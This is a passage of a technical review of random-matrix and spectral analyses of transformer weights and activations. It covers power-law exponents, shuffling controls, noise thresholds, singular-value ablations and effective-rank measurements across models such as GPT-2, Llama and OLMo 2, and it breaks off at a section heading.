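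A layer's shape also distorts the exponent. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier's final layer with 512 rows and 100 columns. The eigenvalues of a random matrix of that shape run from about 0.31 to 2.08, while those of a square one run from 0 to 4. A long, narrow layer can therefore look poorly trained just because of its shape. This matters in transformers because their attention and feed-forward matrices often have different proportions.

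Hu and colleagues cut each matrix into overlapping blocks of the same proportions and pool the blocks' eigenvalues before fitting. They used the corrected exponents to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of the language model LLaMA-7B. With 80% of the weights deleted, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 79.4, compared with 96.0 when they used the uncorrected exponents. So the exponent can be useful for ranking layers even if the tails aren't true power laws.

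### The shuffling control

*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) gives two possible origins for a heavy-tailed spectrum: strong correlations between the weights, or a heavy-tailed distribution of the individual weights. Shuffling all of a matrix's entries can distinguish the two, because it removes outliers caused by correlations but not those caused by extreme weights.

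A single weight must be very large to produce an outlier by itself. Martin and Mahoney state that a rank-one addition to an N × M random matrix creates an outlier only if its size exceeds (NM)^(1/4) times the standard deviation of the entries. A single unusual entry is a rank-one addition, so in a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix it would have to be about 45 standard deviations from zero, which practically never happens when the entries are normally distributed.

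*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, plotted the weights and singular values of GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model. The histograms of individual weights looked close to bell curves, without notable outliers. The singular values in every block declined smoothly, roughly as a power law, and fell rapidly only at the very end. Shuffling entries like these would give a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum, so the long tail must come from correlations between the entries. Conjecture judged the power law by eye on a logarithmic plot, which Thamm and colleagues showed can mislead, but a large gap near the top of the spectrum would have been easy to see.

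*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* applies the shuffling control to three networks trained long after they had grokked. One was a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number). Its test accuracy averaged 97% after it grokked and 68% in the final phase, while its training accuracy stayed at 100%. Before the decline, none of its eight weight matrices had outliers that survived shuffling, but during the decline each had between three and seven. Surviving outliers also accompanied the decline in the other two networks, a digit classifier and an eight-layer transformer that learned to combine facts.

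About 38 outliers remained after shuffling across the digit classifier's layers. Subtracting each layer's average weight left 36, and zeroing as many of the largest entries as there were outliers left 23. The paper takes this as evidence that the outliers are more complex than a few large weights. But shuffling preserves only the values in a matrix, so once the average is ruled out, the outliers can only come from the spread of those values. A simpler explanation is that the test zeroed too few of the large entries. The paper also found that drawing entries at random from the same values, with repeats allowed, gave almost the same number of outliers as shuffling, which supports this explanation.

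Repeatedly removing the surviving outliers raised the digit classifier's test accuracy from 50.3% to 64.5% during 3,000 further passes through the training data. Accuracy reached 58.9% when the researchers edited the largest weights instead, and 50.8% with ordinary training. This is reasonable evidence that the outliers contributed to the overfitting, though removing some of them individually had no effect or lowered accuracy. Surviving outliers also appeared in OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but the researchers didn't test whether they harm those models.

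### Inside a single head's query-key product

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, a 768-dimensional residual stream, and a head dimension of 64. The head dimension limits the rank of each head's query-key product to 64, so the spectrum drops to zero after position 64 whatever the head has learned. Any informative gap must therefore be among the first 64 values.

The single-matrix Marchenko-Pastur edge is the wrong threshold for those 64 values, because multiplying two random matrices spreads the spectrum further. If the average nonzero eigenvalue (squared singular value) is 1, a single random 768 × 64 matrix has eigenvalues between about 0.51 and 1.66. The product of two such matrices has eigenvalues between about 0.38 and 2.04, so using the single-matrix edge would misclassify noise between about 1.66 and 2.04 as outliers.

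*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post still marked as work in progress, avoids this by simulating the product directly. It describes three kinds of head in GPT-2:

- **Heads with a random-like bulk.** Head 6 in layer 7 closely follows the simulation, with only marginal deviations at the upper edge.
- **Heads with outliers.** Head 0 in layer 1 has about four eigenvalues above its bulk.
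- **Heads whose gap closes.** In a minority of heads, mostly in the earliest layers, the bulk spreads down towards zero and the spectrum looks more like a power law.

According to the post, most heads keep a clear gap, but it lies between the bulk and the built-in zeros. This gap shows that a head uses all 64 of its available directions, which is nearly the opposite of a low-dimensional leading subspace. Even within the first layer, some heads have a compact bulk, others have one or two dominant eigenvalues, and a few fall in between. The post doesn't include counts of each kind of head.

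The summary statistics suggest that pronounced outliers are uncommon in GPT-2. Two random matrices of the model's dimensions give a participation ratio of about 55 out of 64, and most of its heads come close to this value. In most heads, the largest eigenvalue is only about four times the smallest nonzero one, compared with about five times for random matrices, so there is little room for a large gap among the nonzero eigenvalues.

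Spectra tend to be more concentrated in larger models. The participation ratio tends to fall with size across the Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the post reports the same trend when it adds LLaMA and Mistral. In GPT-2 medium and some Pythia models, the largest eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the smallest nonzero one, by a factor of millions in the most extreme cases. These models may barely use some of the directions their architecture allows, although numerical error could also explain the smallest eigenvalues. Pythia, LLaMA and Mistral rotate queries and keys according to token position before comparing them, so the product of the query and key weights only partly determines attention in those models.

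### Pretraining and domain adaptation in OLMo 2

In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open family of language models, from scratch on different amounts of text. After 20 billion tokens, the spectra of individual attention heads' query matrices were developing power-law tails, as Martin and Mahoney's theory predicts. From 100 billion tokens on, outliers and several narrow peaks appeared, and neither a power law nor the Marchenko-Pastur law described the spectra. Larger versions, with up to 32 billion parameters, had similarly shaped spectra after trillions of tokens.

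As training continued past the heavy-tailed phase, the singular values of these heads formed separate groups, and the models improved at the same time. However, a spectrum with several peaks has several gaps, and the spectrum alone does not show which gap marks the edge of a useful subspace. The spectra of the feed-forward matrices stayed close to a power-law tail throughout, although the fit worsened with longer training.

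The team then adapted the models to particular domains by training them further on mathematics, instructions, code or ordinary text. The singular values hardly changed, but the singular vectors rotated. To check which mattered, the researchers took the decomposition W = USVᵀ of each matrix in a model adapted to mathematics and replaced S with its values from before the adaptation. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, didn't change. The model's gains from the mathematical text were in the singular vectors, so comparing the spectra alone would not have revealed them.

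Which singular value goes with which direction still matters. Randomly reassigning all the singular values among the directions reduced performance almost to zero, but reassigning them only within the bulk did little harm.

The vectors that rotated most had singular values in the narrow peaks. Part of this rotation may be unimportant, because vectors with nearly equal singular values rotate easily within their shared subspace. Borodin and colleagues compared vectors one by one, but comparing the whole subspace of each peak before and after adaptation would show how much of the rotation took the vectors outside it.

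Adaptation did not always take place in a small subspace either. Borodin and colleagues decomposed the change in each weight matrix and dropped the smallest singular values. In the 1-billion-parameter model, dropping 30% of them reduced GSM8K accuracy by about a tenth. In the 13-billion-parameter model, dropping 70% caused no measurable loss, so its changes were more compressible, but the remaining 30% still covered far more than a handful of directions.

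The shape of a head's spectrum was also a poor guide to its importance. The researchers restored heads to their earlier weights one after another and tracked how quickly the gains in mathematics disappeared. Ordering the heads by how well a power law fitted their spectra worked barely better than a random order. All these results come from one model family and one optimiser, so other models may behave differently.

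### How often a clear gap appears

Only a minority of the transformer weight matrices studied have clear gaps among their nonzero values, and the clearest examples are in attention. In GPT-2, gaps occur in the query-key products of some heads, most prominently in early layers. In OLMo 2, the query matrices of individual heads develop outliers and separate peaks after long pretraining. Feed-forward matrices in both families mostly have smooth tails. These studies don't apply a common threshold to every matrix, so their results can't be used to calculate the percentage of matrices with gaps. A useful count would exclude the drop to zero at the head dimension and compare each query-key product with a product of random matrices of the same size.

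## What happens when parts of a spectrum are removed

Researchers usually use ablation to test whether a network's behaviour depends on the leading subspace. They set chosen singular values of a weight matrix to zero, multiply the factors of W = USVᵀ back together and measure how the network performs. If it does depend on that subspace, performance should drop sharply when the large values are removed but change little when the small ones are. Researchers need both results to support the claim, because almost any large change to the weights will break a network.

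### Deleting small values can raise accuracy

In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced LASER, a method that replaces a weight matrix with a low-rank approximation. They searched over which layer and type of matrix to approximate and how much of the rank to keep. On CounterFact, a set of factual questions, reducing the rank of one feed-forward matrix in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0% without further training.

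The researchers repeated the search for the best cut with three models on eight data sets, choosing the cut on a fifth of the questions and testing it on the rest. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases, and half of those gains were below five percentage points. Loss, which also reflects how much probability the model gives the right answer, got worse in six of those 22 cases. The large gains came mostly from cutting late feed-forward layers. Cutting early ones made performance worse, while attention matrices could lose much of their rank with little effect either way.

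The small components of some matrices hurt performance on some tasks but help with ordinary prediction. On GPT-J's own training text, cutting them from an up-projection matrix raised perplexity from 4.8 to 5.0, and cutting them from a down-projection matrix raised it to 4.9.

The gains were largest for facts that rarely appear in the training data. Before the cut, GPT-J often answered questions about these facts with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components, the model produced either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type. They suggested that the large and small components give conflicting answers, which average out to a generic one. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) develops this explanation, arguing that feed-forward layers hold associations about which words usually come next, and that weakening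 them lets the model infer the answer from the context.

Others have since treated the small components as noise more generally. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) computes a low-rank approximation of each matrix and then fine-tunes only the weights that are largest in the approximation. That may be a good way to choose weights, but LASER's results don't show that small components are noise in most matrices.

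### Deleting a tenth of the spectrum at a time

Staats and colleagues tested the whole spectrum instead of searching for removals that improved performance. They first compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the Marchenko-Pastur law. The attention-output matrices stayed close to the law, but the feed-forward matrices had some singular values above the bulk and others below it.

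Training can produce an outlier below the bulk only if the matrix isn't square, because the bulk then starts above zero and leaves room beneath it. In a square matrix, noise already fills the range down to zero.

To check whether the unusual directions were related to the data, the study compared each matrix's right singular vectors with the eigenvectors of the layer's input activation covariance matrix. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. The overlap was much larger where the spectrum departed from the Marchenko-Pastur law, including among the smallest singular values. In an early block of Llama-8B, the vectors with the smallest singular values overlapped with activation eigenvectors in every matrix type except attention-output. Large inputs along these directions could make up for the small singular values.

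The deletion experiment sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups. It zeroed one group at a time in all of Pythia's matrices of one type and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage in every type. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage decreased as the deleted values got smaller. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall. But in the up- and down-projection matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting tenths from the middle.

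The result for the smallest tenth is more informative than the result for the largest. Deleting the largest tenth changes the weights most, so it would probably do the most damage even if the deleted directions had no special role. Deleting the smallest tenth changes the weights least, so the size of the change can't explain why it did more damage than deleting a middle tenth.

A network can also depend on an untrained matrix, whose spectrum matches pure noise. In a side experiment, Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers but kept the first two layers of one frozen at their random starting weights. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. They then zeroed singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers of each network. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the partly frozen one fell to random guessing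 because its later layers had learned to use the details of those random weights.

### Small singular values and fine-tuning

The same researchers also deleted tenths of the spectrum from BERT before or after fine-tuning it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning kept accuracy within the variation between five training runs, but deleting it afterward lowered accuracy sharply. Deleting the largest tenth after fine-tuning lowered accuracy almost to the level of guessing.

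The February 2025 version of the paper concluded that small singular values become important only after fine-tuning, and used this to explain why LASER, which involved no fine-tuning, could benefit from deleting them. The comparison doesn't establish this, because fine-tuning could repair the damage when the deletion came first, but no training followed when the deletion came after fine-tuning. A fairer test would give the network the same amount of training after the deletion in both cases. The Pythia results also conflict with the conclusion, because the smallest tenth of the singular values in the feed-forward matrices mattered there without any fine-tuning.

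LASER and the Pythia experiment may not conflict much. Both found that deleting small components raises perplexity, and LASER's gains were on selected tasks, after a search for the best components to delete.

Staats and colleagues were more cautious in the abstract of the final version, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They wrote that the smallest tenth "can be" the third most influential after fine-tuning, and they added a mathematical model to the paper of how small singular values can carry more information than larger ones. They also dropped a warning from the February abstract that deleting small values from an aligned model may undo its alignment. That is possible, but a drop in BERT's accuracy on yes-or-no questions is very indirect evidence for it.

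Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found that deleting small components after fine-tuning can be useful. They decomposed the change fine-tuning made to each weight matrix, kept only the largest components, and added these to the original weights. Across three models and four classification tasks, this reduced the models' reliance on misleading shortcuts in the data by up to a factor of five, while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points.

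This doesn't contradict the BERT experiment, because the two decompositions are of different matrices. A direction with a small singular value in the fine-tuned weights may have a large one in the change made by fine-tuning, and vice versa. Any claim that small singular values don't matter after fine-tuning therefore needs to specify the matrix.

### Deleting everything above the noise threshold

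*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* divides the spectrum at the estimated Marchenko-Pastur edge rather than into tenths. It counts the outliers above this edge in the attention matrices of 11 models, then zeroes either the outliers or randomly chosen values from the bulk. The number of bulk values zeroed is either equal to the number of outliers or a fixed fraction of it.

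The tests were HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Random guessing scores 0.25 on both. The table also shows what share of each matrix's energy the deletion removed. Energy is the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the squared weights. For the bulk deletions, the share is an estimate from the published average counts and energies.

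| Model | Values zeroed | Energy removed | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 112,458 outliers, all attention matrices | 44–88% | 0.814 → 0.256 | 0.627 → 0.269 |
| Llama-2-7B | 186,273 bulk values, all attention matrices | 7–11% | 0.760 → 0.710 | 0.458 → 0.329 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47,676 bulk values, attention-output matrices | 8% | 0.821 → 0.789 | 0.660 → 0.606 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7,013 bulk values, value matrices | 15% | 0.821 → 0.649 | 0.660 → 0.254 |

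The paper concludes that the outliers hold a dominant part of the learned structure and that the bulk also holds some. The claim about the outliers is weaker because the threshold flags far too many values as outliers and the bulk deletions are much smaller changes than the outlier deletion.

### What the threshold flags in a random matrix

In Llama-2-7B, on average, 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values in each query matrix count as outliers. That is 37% of the matrix's directions, too many to call a small subspace. Applying the same threshold to a random matrix shows how many singular values it would flag by chance.

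*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* estimates the noise level as median(s²)/(1 + g), where s are the singular values and g is the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter. If the threshold is the standard edge, it equals this estimate times (1 + √g)². For a square matrix, g is 1, so the noise estimate is half the median of s² and the threshold is 4 times that, or twice the median.

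Now take a large, purely random square matrix, scaled so that its squared singular values average 1. Its singular values lie between 0 and 2. If one writes a singular value as s = 2 sin(θ/2), the share of values below it is

(θ + sin θ) / π

1. **The median.** The share is one half when θ = 0.832. This gives s = 0.808, so the median of s² is 0.653.
2. **The threshold.** Twice the median is 1.306, which corresponds to s = 1.143 and θ = 1.216.
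3. **The share above it.** The share below the threshold is (1.216 + 0.938)/π = 0.686, so 31.4% of the values lie above it.

In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of pure noise, the threshold would therefore flag about 1,288 values as signal, and these would hold about 72% of the energy. The right number is zero or close to it, because the true edge is at s² = 4, about three times as high as the threshold. The error comes from the noise estimate, which is 0.33 here instead of 1. The paper mentions that its approximate median formula "differs slightly" from the exact one, but for square matrices the two differ by a factor of three.

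The published counts look much like this baseline.

| Matrix | Singular values | Flagged | Flagged in pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, query | 4,096 | 1,519 | 1,288 |
| Llama-2-7B, value | 4,096 | 1,392 | 1,288 |
| BERT-base, query | 768 | 275 | 241 |
| Llama-3-8B, value | 1,024 | 219 | about 138 |

Compared with the noise baseline, Llama-3-8B's value matrices have, if anything, more concentrated structure than Llama-2-7B's. They have 59% more flagged singular values than pure noise would, while Llama-2-7B's have only 8% more. The paper interprets Llama-3-8B's much lower outlier count as a sign of less concentrated structure, but noise alone would also give a lower count. Four query heads share each value head in Llama-3-8B, so its value matrices have only 1,024 rows and therefore fewer singular values to flag. For a matrix with sides in the ratio 4 to 1, the same formula also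 flags only about 13% of the singular values of pure noise.

The trained matrices still don't look random. The flagged query values in Llama-2-7B hold 87.8% of the energy, clearly more than 72%. But most of the values that the paper calls signal would appear even in a matrix without any signal. With the exact median, the threshold for a square matrix would be 6.1 times the median instead of twice, and far fewer values would probably pass. Even that threshold would assume independent weights, which training doesn't produce.

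### Equal counts and equal energy

The bulk deletions are the control for the outlier deletion. They remove the same number of values, but a fair control should change the weights by the same amount. In the stepped spectrum of two 10s and 98 ones, zeroing the two largest values removes 67% of the energy, while zeroing two of the ones removes 0.7%. If the outlier deletion did more damage, that might only be because it removed a hundred times as much energy.

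The same problem arises in Llama-2-7B. Zeroing as many bulk values as there are outliers removes an estimated 7% of the energy of a query matrix and 11% of the energy of a value matrix. Zeroing the outliers would have removed 88% and 79%. The paper reports deleting outliers spectrally only in Mistral-7B and bulk values only in the Llama models, so no model has had both treatments.

An energy-matched control would remove the same energy from both parts of the spectrum. Researchers can't do this by deleting more of the bulk, because in these query matrices the entire bulk holds only 12% of the energy. They could make the change to the outliers smaller instead:

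- **Delete fewer outliers.** Choose outliers at random until their combined energy equals that of the deleted bulk values.
- **Shrink all the outliers.** In a Llama-2-7B query matrix, reducing every outlier by 29% changes the weights by as much as the count-matched bulk deletion, since 0.29² × 88% is about 7%.
- **Add noise.** Add a random matrix with the same energy as the deletion, to see how much damage a change of that size does in no particular direction.

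Each version needs several random draws, since the damage may depend on which values are chosen. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* acknowledges that its bulk deletions were not repeated with different draws. If shrinking the outliers did much more damage than an equal change to the bulk, that would be good evidence that the leading directions are especially important.

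The share of energy removed doesn't fully explain the published results. Deleting bulk values from Llama-3-8B's value matrices removed about twice the share of energy that deleting them from its attention-output matrices did, but the drop in MMLU was 7.5 times as large. Part of the difference may come from the shared value heads, because damage to one affects four query heads. MMLU may also exaggerate the loss. The model has to give the letter of the correct option, and it can lose the ability to match letters to answers while keeping the knowledge. HellaSwag scores fell much less, and accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 0.812 to 0.779. Still, the model needed the deleted values, even though they were all below a threshold that was already too low.

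### Equal changes that matter unequally

Energy matching treats all input directions alike, but a layer's inputs are larger along some directions than others. A better control might match the change in the layer's output on real text. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) showed that even this control can mislead when applied to the unembedding, the last matrix of a language model. This matrix turns the final residual-stream vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities.

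Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" equal probability as the next word. Raising one logit slightly and lowering the other by the same amount changes the prediction. Making the same change to two words with near-zero probability barely affects the prediction, although the logits move equally far. A singular value of the unembedding measures how far the logits move across the whole vocabulary, most of which is irrelevant in any given context.

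Xu divided the unembedding's singular directions into twenty groups by singular value and ran ten models on 1,024 web documents. In each document, Xu replaced the part of the final vector that lay in the group with the smallest singular values with its average over other documents. As a control, Xu made a change of equal length within a random subspace. The changes in the lowest group moved the logits less than the random changes did, as expected from the small singular values, but in every model they increased the loss several times as much on average.

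The effect varied a lot between documents. The total change in the prediction was larger than for the random control in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. In those documents, the two most likely next words tended to differ mainly along the lowest group of directions. In such cases, the directions with small singular values help to decide between plausible words.

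The usual compression method, which keeps the directions with the largest singular values, does badly here for the same reason. In all ten models, Xu found that removing 5, 10 or 20% of the directions this way raised the loss more than removing the same number at random. When Xu instead ranked the same directions by their estimated effect on the prediction, removing 10 or 20% raised the loss less than random removal in every model.

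## What the spectra of embeddings and activations look like

A weight spectrum describes what a matrix would do to inputs spread evenly over all directions. Activation spectra describe the vectors a network computes, so they are more direct evidence about whether it works in a small subspace. They also depend on choices that weight spectra don't involve, such as which tokens to record and whether to subtract the average vector.

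### The average vector

Without subtracting the average vector μ, one decomposes Σ + μμᵀ instead of the covariance matrix Σ. The extra term adds the squared length of μ along the direction of μ. Suppose 1,000 independent coordinates each have mean 0.5 and variance 1. After centring, all 1,000 eigenvalues are 1 and the participation ratio is 1,000. Without centring, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 1,000 × 0.5² = 251, the others stay at 1, and the participation ratio falls to about 24.

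Feed-forward layers often have such a mean before any training. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average output is positive. If a unit's input follows a standard normal distribution, its output has a mean of 0.40 and a mean square of 0.5. In a wide layer of such units, the mean direction holds about 32% of the energy, which limits the stable rank to about 3 whatever the width. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025) proves such bounds for randomly initialised networks and reports low stable ranks throughout the training of a small language model. Those measurements include the mean, so they don't show that the model had learned a compact subspace.

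Layer normalisation, which many transformers apply before each layer, doesn't replace centring. It subtracts the average of a token's own coordinates, whereas centring subtracts each coordinate's average over all tokens.

### Which tokens, and how many

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) records only the last token of each of 15,000 texts, because that token's vector draws on the whole text and determines the next prediction. Jha and Reagen record every token. Using only last tokens also excludes the first token, which is often a special case, and removes most of the variation due to position if the texts are equally long.

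As with pure noise, too few samples make activations look lower-dimensional than they are. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives a simple approximation. When one records all of a layer's coordinates for P inputs, it comes to

1/measured ≈ 1/true + 1/P

where both dimensions are participation ratios. If the true ratio is 200, then 483 sentences give about 141, and 48 sentences give about 39. The paper tested Llama 3 on 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low, although the pattern across layers survived.

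Noise in the vectors has the opposite effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages each token's vector over several contexts, and the leftover variation between contexts adds variance to every direction. The variance across contexts differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, enough to distort any comparison. The paper corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves and using the covariance between them, since unrelated noise averages out.

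### Smooth decay instead of a gap

Published activation spectra mostly decline smoothly. In *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2025) found that the jth-largest eigenvalue falls roughly as j^(−α), with α below 1. This exponent describes the ranked eigenvalues directly, so a value of 1 corresponds to 2 on Martin and Mahoney's scale. α rises gradually across layers and during fine-tuning, though the trend across layers may not hold for all models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the concentration of variance changed similarly across layers in BERT, Gemma and Llama, but GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia showed opposite trends in their middle layers.

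When the exponent α is above 1, the number of directions needed for 90% of the variance levels off as models get wider, but when α is below 1, it grows in proportion to the width. With 1,000 dimensions, that number is about 670 when α is 0.8 and about 175 when α is 1.25, although neither spectrum has a gap.

Measurements differ on whether the exponent for transformers is above or below 1. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3. The largest were in deep layers before training, so a steep spectrum alone isn't evidence of learning. Part of the disagreement may come from fitting different parts of the spectrum, since few real spectra follow a single power law throughout.

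Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, fix the range of eigenvalues in advance, using 100 to 200 in 12-layer models and 400 to 800 in 48-layer models. When they trained models with different batch sizes to the same loss, the activation spectra still differed. Runs that differed only in their random starting point had much more similar spectra, so part of the difference comes from the training procedure.

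In the same experiments, runs with a steeper tail early in training needed more text to reach the target loss. The rank correlation averaged 0.97 within each 12-layer model design, though each correlation was calculated from at most six batch sizes. The 2025 study linked steeper tails (larger exponents) to better generalisation, so a steep tail isn't good or bad in itself.

### How effective rank changes during training

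Li and colleagues tracked RankMe, an entropy-based effective rank computed from covariance eigenvalues, through the pretraining of OLMo 2 and Pythia models. In the last layer, it fell sharply during learning-rate warmup, rose two- to threefold, then fell again. The loss fell almost steadily throughout.

Li and colleagues also followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through post-training. Effective rank rose while the model learned from example answers and human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems within 16 attempts but fewer within 256. They connect the lower rank with less varied answers, though they acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational.

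Their ablation is more informative about what the model needs. When they kept only the ten leading directions, Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 83.8% to 22.5%. Removing the leading directions barely changed accuracy. Keeping only ten directions is an extreme cut, and keeping a few hundred might have been enough. But removing the leading directions should have done more harm if they held most of the information the model needed for these questions.

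Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, tested how many directions a model needs. They removed one type of activation from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then restored its directions in order of size until they had reversed 99% of the resulting increase in loss.

| Activations | Effective rank, as a share of all dimensions | Directions needed to recover 99% |
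|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | about 60% | 39.1% |
| Feed-forward outputs | about 90% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 96.9% |

The effective ranks look high partly because Wang and colleagues use the singular values of the activation table, which are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. If the covariance eigenvalues were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100, their method would give an effective rank of 84, while RankMe would give 40. The last column is the same whether singular values or eigenvalues are used, and it is strong evidence that this layer's residual stream does not work in a small leading subspace, although attention writes to it through far fewer directions.

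### Before and after the nonlinearity

Jha and Reagen compared feed-forward activations before and after the nonlinear function in GPT-2-style and Llama-style models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. A few directions held most of the variance before the function, but the participation ratio was higher and the spectrum flatter after it.

An eigenvalue gap before a nonlinearity doesn't imply a gap after it, because a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately can add dimensions. Suppose all the vectors lie on one straight line, so the covariance matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue. If ReLU sets different coordinates to zero along different stretches of the line, the outputs follow a bent path that may span many dimensions.

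The size of the change depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. In the early layers of a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters, AdamW produced spectra that were very concentrated before the nonlinearity and much flatter after it. Muon, which makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, kept the vectors spread out from the start. It also gave the lowest perplexity, but the comparison doesn't show that the flatter spectra were the reason.

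These results are compatible with the low stable ranks that Davis and Drusvyatskiy measured after the nonlinearity, because Jha and Reagen subtract the mean and the participation ratio depends less on the largest value than stable rank does.

### Random-matrix thresholds for activations

*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) treats eigenvalues inside a fitted Marchenko-Pastur bulk as noise and the outliers as signal. The procedure trains a network on a task, projects a layer's activations onto the outlier directions, and fine-tunes the smaller network to imitate the larger one before moving to the next layer. It removed 80.9% of BERT-base's parameters, and average accuracy on three language tasks rose by 1.8%.

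This is good evidence that a much smaller network can do those tasks, but weaker evidence that the original network used only the outlier directions, because fine-tuning could rebuild what each projection removed. The threshold is also adjustable, since it depends on a noise estimate taken from a chosen quantile of the spectrum. Quantiles around the median gave the best balance of size and accuracy.

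*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) takes the same approach but acknowledges that trained activations rarely follow the pure Marchenko-Pastur law. When the eigenvalues of the activations decline smoothly, there is no clear place to set a threshold, as with heavy-tailed weight spectra.

Ettori also used activation spectra to detect hallucinations, answers that the source text doesn't support. Ettori trained a small classifier on statistics from a sliding window of about 30 activation vectors. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifier gave a hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a sound one 89% of the time. To induce hallucinations, Ettori replaced half the questions with ones whose answers weren't in the accompanying text, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise mismatched questions.

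### Word frequency

Some of the best-known leading directions have little to do with what a text means. In 2018, Mu and Viswanath found that older word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context, share a large mean, and that several of their leading principal components partly track word frequency. Removing the mean and those components improved the embeddings' scores on word-similarity tests.

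Token frequency still affects the spectrum in transformers, especially when researchers count every occurrence of a token in running text instead of each vocabulary entry once. Suppose an untrained model gave every token a vector of the same length, perpendicular to all the others. Before centring, the eigenvalue along each token's direction would be proportional to the token's frequency. Word frequencies fall roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the spectrum would be close to a power law even though the model had learned nothing. If the most common token made up 5% of the text, the stable rank couldn't exceed 20. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove a related bound for transformers at initialisation, which depends on token frequencies and depth but not on width.

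Token frequency may also explain some of the changes during training. Li and colleagues built a small linear model that reproduced the fall, rise and second fall in effective rank, but only when some tokens were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. Common tokens separated first, and rarer ones later had to share directions already in use.

A direction that tracks token frequency is still useful to a language model, which has to predict common tokens more often than rare ones. To test whether an eigenvalue gap reflects anything besides frequency, one can resample the text so that all tokens are equally common and recompute the spectrum.

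### A few huge values

In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel showed that one to three coordinates can dominate the measured similarity between vectors in models such as GPT-2 and BERT. Centring removes the effect of a coordinate whose value is large and constant, but it does not remove the massive activations that Sun and colleagues described in 2024. These values are thousands of times the typical size or more and occur on only a few tokens, usually including the first.

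Massive activations now offer a good explanation for a pattern that researchers had already noticed. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, found that one direction dominates in the middle layers of text-generating transformers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a single long vector is enough to cause this. If M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, the largest singular value of the activation table satisfies

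σ₁² ≥ M + aR

where a, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. Take 1,000 tokens, with the first vector 1,000 times as long as the others. M is then about 1,000 times R, and one direction holds at least 99.9% of the energy even if a is zero. Subtracting the mean removes only about a thousandth of M, because one token in a thousand barely moves the mean.

In Llama 3 8B, removing the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token prevented the massive activation. Normalised entropy, which is low when one direction dominates, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The share of heads attending strongly to the first token fell from at least 85% to zero. Results were similar in other models, though some develop massive activations in several stages, and in those, removing only one stage had a partial effect.

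The dominant direction in these layers therefore comes from a nearly fixed signal on one token, not from the content of the text. This signal still affects how the network works. A head that attends to the first token adds almost nothing to the residual stream, because that token's value vector is close to zero. It makes sense to leave such tokens out of studies of content. Wang and colleagues, for example, dropped vectors whose lengths were more than five standard deviations from the average.

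### Position in the text

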